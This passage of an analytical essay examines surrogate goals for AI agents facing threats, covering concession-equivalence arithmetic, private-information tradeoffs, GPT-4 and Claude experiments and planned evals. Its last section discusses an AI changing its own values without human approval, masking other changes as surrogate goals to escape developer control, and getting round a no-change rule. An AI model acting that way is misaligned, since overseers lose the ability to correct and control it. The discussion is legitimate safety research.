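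In a third example, the user has infringed Alice's copyright, and Alice says she will burn $20,000 unless the user pays her $1,000. The model's instructions are to respond as if she had threatened to spend the $20,000 on suing. This makes sense because Alice might otherwise sue. But the agent then treats a rightful claim like extortion, and a builder who wants it to distinguish the two has to specify which claims are rightful.

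### Concession equivalence

DiGiovanni gives a precise condition for how the agent should respond. A policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the agent is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against the original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. The agenda uses "concession-equivalent" when α is only slightly above 1.

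Take the competitor that threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertisements. Suppose the market is worth $150 to the competitor and the agent gives in to this threat 60 per cent of the time. The competitor can expect

0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 100 = $50.

If α is 1, threatening to burn $100 is worth as much to the competitor as threatening to spend $100 on advertising. If α is 1.25, the agent responds to a threat to burn $80 as it would to a threat of $100 of advertising, so the competitor can expect 0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 80 = $58.

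DiGiovanni allows a higher α because the threatener may doubt the surrogate goal. Suppose the competitor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent is only pretending to have the goal and will never give in to a surrogate threat. With α at 1, a surrogate threat is worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 = $42.50, so the competitor prefers the advertisements. With α at 1.25, it is worth 0.95 × 58 − 0.05 × 80 = $51.10, and the competitor switches to the surrogate threat.

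The discount can also attract new threats. A second company might trust the agent completely and be able to earn $55 by spending its time on something else. It would never have threatened the owner with advertisements, because that threat would be worth only $50 to it. With the surrogate goal in place, it will threaten to burn $80, and the owner will lose the market 60 per cent of the time. Against this company, the owner would have been better off without the surrogate goal.

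Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, and threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive. In the example, an α of about 1.21 would exactly compensate the competitor for its doubt, making the goal neutral towards it, but the same α would be friendly towards the company that has no doubts. Neutrality depends on the particular threatener, so an agent that faces many threateners can't be neutral towards all of them with a single α.

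Costs also change over time. Advances in mining, for example, might make platinum spheres cheap. Baumann therefore suggests a rule that changes the surrogate with the circumstances, so that it is always about as easy to threaten as the original goal. Threatening to burn money avoids the problem with platinum, but many costs of real threats aren't financial. Oesterheld and colleagues, in one example, treat hiring an assassin for $50,000 as equivalent to burning $50,000, setting aside the risk of prison. Someone who fears prison would much rather burn the money. To stay neutral, the agent would have to ignore threats to burn money unless the sum were much larger than $50,000. Otherwise the surrogate goal would cancel part of the law's deterrent effect.

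### When the threatener's costs are unknown

A builder may not know how much it would cost a threatener to carry out a threat. For example, the competitor may have already paid for advertising space that it doesn't need, so hostile advertisements would cost it less than the agent thinks. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that such a threatener will keep targeting the original goal even if the surrogate looks like the better target to everyone else. The simplest remedy is to make the surrogate more attractive to threaten, but this worsens the agent's bargaining position.

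*Surrogate goals and private information* puts this tradeoff into a model. Let θ_O be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θ_S its payoff from carrying out a threat against the surrogate. Only the threatener knows these numbers. They are usually negative, but can be positive if, for example, going through with the threat builds a useful reputation. This possibility makes threats believable. A target that would lose T if the threatener carried out an ordinary threat, and R by giving in, should give in when

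R < P(θ_O ≥ 0) × T.

If T is 100 and R is 40, the target should pay when it thinks the threatener is more than 40 per cent likely to carry out the threat.

Once the target has a fully credible surrogate goal, the threatener targets the surrogate whenever θ_S is greater than θ_O. If *p* is the probability that the threatener carries out its threat, the target's expected gain is

*p* × T × P(θ_S > θ_O).

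The target's loss comes from bargaining. In the Nash solution for threats, the payment rises by half of any reduction in the threatener's cost, multiplied by the credibility of the threat. Write κ for that credibility, to keep it separate from the cost ratio α. The expected bargaining loss is then

κ × E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)] / 2.

In Baumann's example, the two payoffs are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate's average is higher by μ, so a larger μ means a more threatener-friendly surrogate. The table applies his formulas to a fully credible threat (κ = 1) and two levels of expected harm, *p* × T.

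| μ | Chance that the threatener targets the surrogate | Expected bargaining loss | Net gain if expected harm is 1 | Net gain if expected harm is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 2.30 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 4.72 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | −0.10 | 8.19 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | −0.52 | 8.33 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2.00 | −1.00 | 7.98 |

At μ = 0, both threats require the same resources from the threatener on average, but the threatener still gains because it can now choose whichever threat requires less. Half of all threats also still target the original goal, so a surrogate goal cannot be both strictly neutral and reliable at deflecting threats here.

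The tradeoff is milder when the two costs rise and fall together. If their difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, instead of about 1.4 as in the table, a μ of 0.4 deflects 98 per cent of threats for an expected loss of 0.2. This supports Baumann's advice to choose a surrogate whose vulnerability closely follows that of the original goal. It also favours burning money as the surrogate for threats that mainly cost money, and counts against it for threats whose main cost is the risk of prison.

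### Who decides how much to give up

With private information, a surrogate goal that deflects most threats is no longer an SPI in the strict sense. A target that would have paid 40 by default may now pay 41 because its surrogate is cheaper to threaten, which leaves it worse off. Adopting the surrogate can still be worthwhile in expectation, but judging whether it is requires estimating how likely threateners are to carry out their threats and how bad that would be.

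The best μ for the target also depends heavily on the expected harm. It is about 0.2 if the expected harm is 1 and about 2.7 if the expected harm is 10. A business owner protecting her own reputation can reasonably make this choice herself. The choice is harder when the people who pay aren't the people at risk, as when someone threatens to kill people to pressure a company's AI system. A company that counted only its own liability would want a surrogate that gives little away, while the potential victims would want one that gives away much more.

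The choice also affects other people, since a threatener who collects more can threaten more targets. A developer that sells the same agent to thousands of customers will probably choose one setting for all of them. The model can show which setting suits each group best, but not whose preference should decide.

Baumann describes another tradeoff, involving credibility. Observers learn what an agent cares about partly by watching what it does. An agent that avoids death every day clearly wants to live, but a good surrogate goal doesn't affect everyday behaviour, so observers see no evidence of it. The agent could prove that it cares about its surrogate goal by spending some resources on it, but that would leave fewer for the principal's goals. Baumann hopes developers can avoid this tradeoff by building AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

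### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe to be the first experiments on surrogate goals. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which they then checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Every scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener will waste the money on something like cutting up pineapples. A good agent should ignore pointless threats and give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it would to the ordinary one.

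They tried four methods:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to treat the burning of $1,000 like $1,000 spent on harming the user.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it, or a stronger model, answered ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** One prompt asks the model whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second prompt has the model rewrite the threat as an ordinary one. A third prompt, with no mention of surrogate goals, asks for a response to the rewritten text.
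- **Three steps with a fine-tuned translator.** This is the same procedure, except that the researchers train a model specially for the rewriting.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all far weaker than current systems. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. For the translator, they used 71 scenarios for training and 30 for testing.

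For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the original model gave in to the ordinary threat and how often the modified one gave in to the surrogate threat. They squared the difference between the two probabilities and averaged the result over all scenarios. With so few samples, the average squared difference would be 0.025 by chance alone if both true probabilities were 50 per cent. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of this noise, so a very good method can score slightly below zero.

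| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much worse than the others | A little over 5% with written reasoning, more than 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The ranking in the second column was the same for every model. The version with a fine-tuned translator also did better than prompting. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so the three-step method gave usable results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

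The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios in which someone might save banknotes from burning, such as an accidental fire or a piece of performance art. The 9 per cent figure is for fine-tuned models that also received the surrogate-goal prompt. Oesterheld and colleagues also checked for other side effects. Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on general tests of ability. Prompting noticeably changed responses to ordinary threats and had inconsistent effects on responses to pointless ones. It also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on the ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. Prompting didn't lower GPT-4's scores on those tests, but GPT-4 refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements about goals and values. The researchers favour the three-step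 method overall.

These results suggest that the technical part is feasible, at least when the agent can only give in or refuse. But an average can hide the cases that matter most. An average squared difference of 0.001 could mean that the model is off by about 3 percentage points in every scenario, or exactly right in 100 scenarios and off by 32 points in one. A threatener who knew about that one scenario could exploit it.

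Squaring also weights errors in both directions equally, although they hurt different people. If the agent gives in to surrogate threats too rarely, threateners go back to real ones. If it gives in too often, the owner loses money and threateners gain. Someone who mainly wants to prevent violence would accept more of the second error to avoid the first.

In real disputes, a response to an ordinary threat may have no obvious counterpart for the surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a target that responds to hostile advertisements by running positive ones. It's unclear what the corresponding response to burning money would be. An ordinary threat might also draw in a third party when the surrogate threat would not. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. This would show whether the surrogate changes bargaining power,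 even if some responses have no counterpart.

### Copying the agent's readiness to give in

The experiments measure success by comparing the modified model's behaviour with the original's. If the original gave in to ScamCo 30 per cent of the time, the modified model should too, whether or not 30 per cent was sensible. The builder therefore does not have to decide how often David ought to pay, but the modified model keeps the original's tendency to give in to threats or refuse them.

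That attitude came partly from the researchers. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues weren't sure whether this was unreasonable, but it would have made the experiment trivial, because a model that refuses every threat already treats surrogate and ordinary threats alike. Other models gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore wrote longer instructions telling the model to maximise expected utility, act only for the user's benefit, ignore silly threats and always give in to highly effective ones. In one example, they recommend that a parent who can afford it pay a kidnapper $50,000.

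These instructions are legitimate in an experiment on matching, but a developer who used them in a product would be taking a side on whether people should pay ransoms and whether an agent should consider anyone besides its user. Leaving the instructions out wouldn't make the product neutral either, because the model would then behave however its training had shaped it to.

Copying is hardest to defend when giving in means wronging someone else. The researchers label scenarios in which the demand itself is immoral, such as when the target would have to lie or hurt a third party. Suppose an agent would sometimes agree to hurt someone to save its owner from serious harm. With an exact surrogate goal, it would agree to hurt someone just as often to keep a stranger from burning banknotes. The owner could say that the policy as a whole prevents real threats, but the victim would have suffered to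 prevent an outcome that would have harmed nobody. A builder could make the agent refuse all such demands, under both ordinary and surrogate threats. The agent's responses to the two kinds of threat would still match, but threateners would lose leverage they had by default, so the change would no longer be neutral towards them.

Apart from any concern about the model's welfare, the three-step method raises a question of honesty. The model that makes the final decision reads a false statement that ScamCo will spread rumours. The researchers separate the steps partly to keep this model from knowing that the threat is harmless, since that knowledge might make it less inclined to give in. The deception seems small, but a developer that had promised never to mislead its models would need a different method.

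### Testing for behaviour that rules out SPIs

An AI system might also make SPIs impossible before anyone has considered them, for instance by binding itself to a demand. DiGiovanni's agenda includes tests for this. Some will check whether models endorse commitments that could rule out an SPI, including when a user asks for one, and whether they fail to suggest an SPI where it's clearly advisable. Others will look for poor reasoning, such as misjudging whether something is an SPI after reading the definition, making plain mistakes about other parties' incentives, being overconfident about questions on which experts disagree, or rushing into a high-stakes commitment when there was time to learn more. The plan is to start with conversations, move on to negotiations between AI agents, and then see whether giving models information about SPIs improves their behaviour.

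This work is at an early stage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group has published a brief report on models' willingness to make such commitments and is building a benchmark to test how well models understand SPIs, but it has very few people to do the work. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how much we can learn about future models from current ones.

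Some of these failures are mistakes by ordinary standards of logic and evidence. If a model is given the payoffs in the Demand Game and classifies plain disarmament as an SPI, its answer is wrong regardless of anyone's views on war. A model is also wrong if it describes an open question as settled, although the field is so small that the experts who decide which questions are open may mostly share one outlook.

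A commitment is unwise only relative to some aim. Suppose a user wants as much of a disputed resource as possible but would hate a war. If the user's agent has an hour to check what the other side has done, but commits to demanding 60 per cent without checking, it has served the user badly by the user's own standards. Now suppose the user has read about SPIs and still wants an unconditional commitment, because they value a reputation for never compromising more than the outcome of this dispute. A model that warns the user and then complies hasn't obviously made a mistake. Calling its compliance a failure assumes that avoiding catastrophic conflict matters more than this user's wishes, which is a value judgement, though one many people would share.

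DiGiovanni restricts the tests to unambiguous failures. This removes many contestable cases, since under the agenda there can be legitimate reasons not to use an SPI. But someone still has to decide which failures are unambiguous, and the follow-up guide, *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, describes its standard as the writer's "rough sense" of what counts as unambiguously bad. That is candid for early work, and the standard would be more convincing if critics of SPIs rated the same cases.

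Choosing which mistakes to look for is a separate decision. A model can also err by recommending an SPI too readily, such as one that keeps two shops' prices high at their customers' expense. Tests of understanding might catch some of these errors, but the programme's main purpose is to keep SPIs available. If developers correct only the mistakes that rule SPIs out, they will make SPIs more common, even if every correction is justified. Someone who thinks SPIs are usually good will welcome that, but anyone worried about collusion would want developers to test for the opposite mistakes too.

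### Rules against changing values

A developer worried about misalignment might forbid its AI system to change its own values without human approval. DiGiovanni points out that such a rule could prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal when it needs one. In the agenda's example, a war between AI systems has wiped out humanity, so nobody is left to give approval. The agenda proposes an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the system can't possibly check with humans. According to the agenda, this exception should add minimal risk of misalignment.

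The exception is narrow, but the system would have to judge for itself whether both conditions hold. A system trying to escape its developer's control could describe some other change as a surrogate goal, and an enemy could cut its communications to make it believe that nobody was left to ask. Developers who value strict control therefore have reason to refuse the exception even if they like surrogate goals. The example also assumes that it matters what AI systems do to each other, or to other beings, after humans are gone. Someone who wants to prevent suffering in the far future will accept that assumption, but a developer concerned only with its customers may see no reason to weaken a safety rule for that case.

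Surrogate goals depend on a rule against changing values because, as Yudkowsky saw, an agent has a reason to drop an aversion that only attracts threats. Baumann proposes that the agent commit to keeping its new values, though he notes that ruling out all changes could be a mistake if the agent later finds a good reason for one. In the comments on his post, he adds that other agents might punish an agent for dropping its surrogate goal to improve its bargaining position. A reader replies that an agent could get around a rule against changing the goal by changing how it makes decisions, or might end its own existence to escape the threats.

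Another suggestion in the comments is to choose an outcome that sometimes occurs naturally and takes few resources to prevent. The agent would then have a reason to keep caring about it even when nobody was making threats. The surrogate goal would also be more credible, because observers could watch the agent preventing the outcome. The drawback is that the principal would spend some resources on pointless prevention.

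Some methods avoid the conflict by leaving the system's values unchanged. The three-step method changes only the procedure around the model, and humans can approve that procedure in advance. Baumann mentions agents that follow updateless decision theory, and so choose the best overall policy instead of the best action at each moment. Such an agent could take surrogate threats seriously without acquiring a new goal, because doing so is part of a good policy.

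Developers could also build in the surrogate goal from the start, so that the system never has to change its own values. The goal would then be in place before the system made other commitments, as foreknowledge independence may require. But the developers would have to choose the surrogate long before they knew who would threaten the system or how many resources those threats would take. If the surrogate later became too easy to threaten, a strict rule against changing values would stop the system from replacing it.
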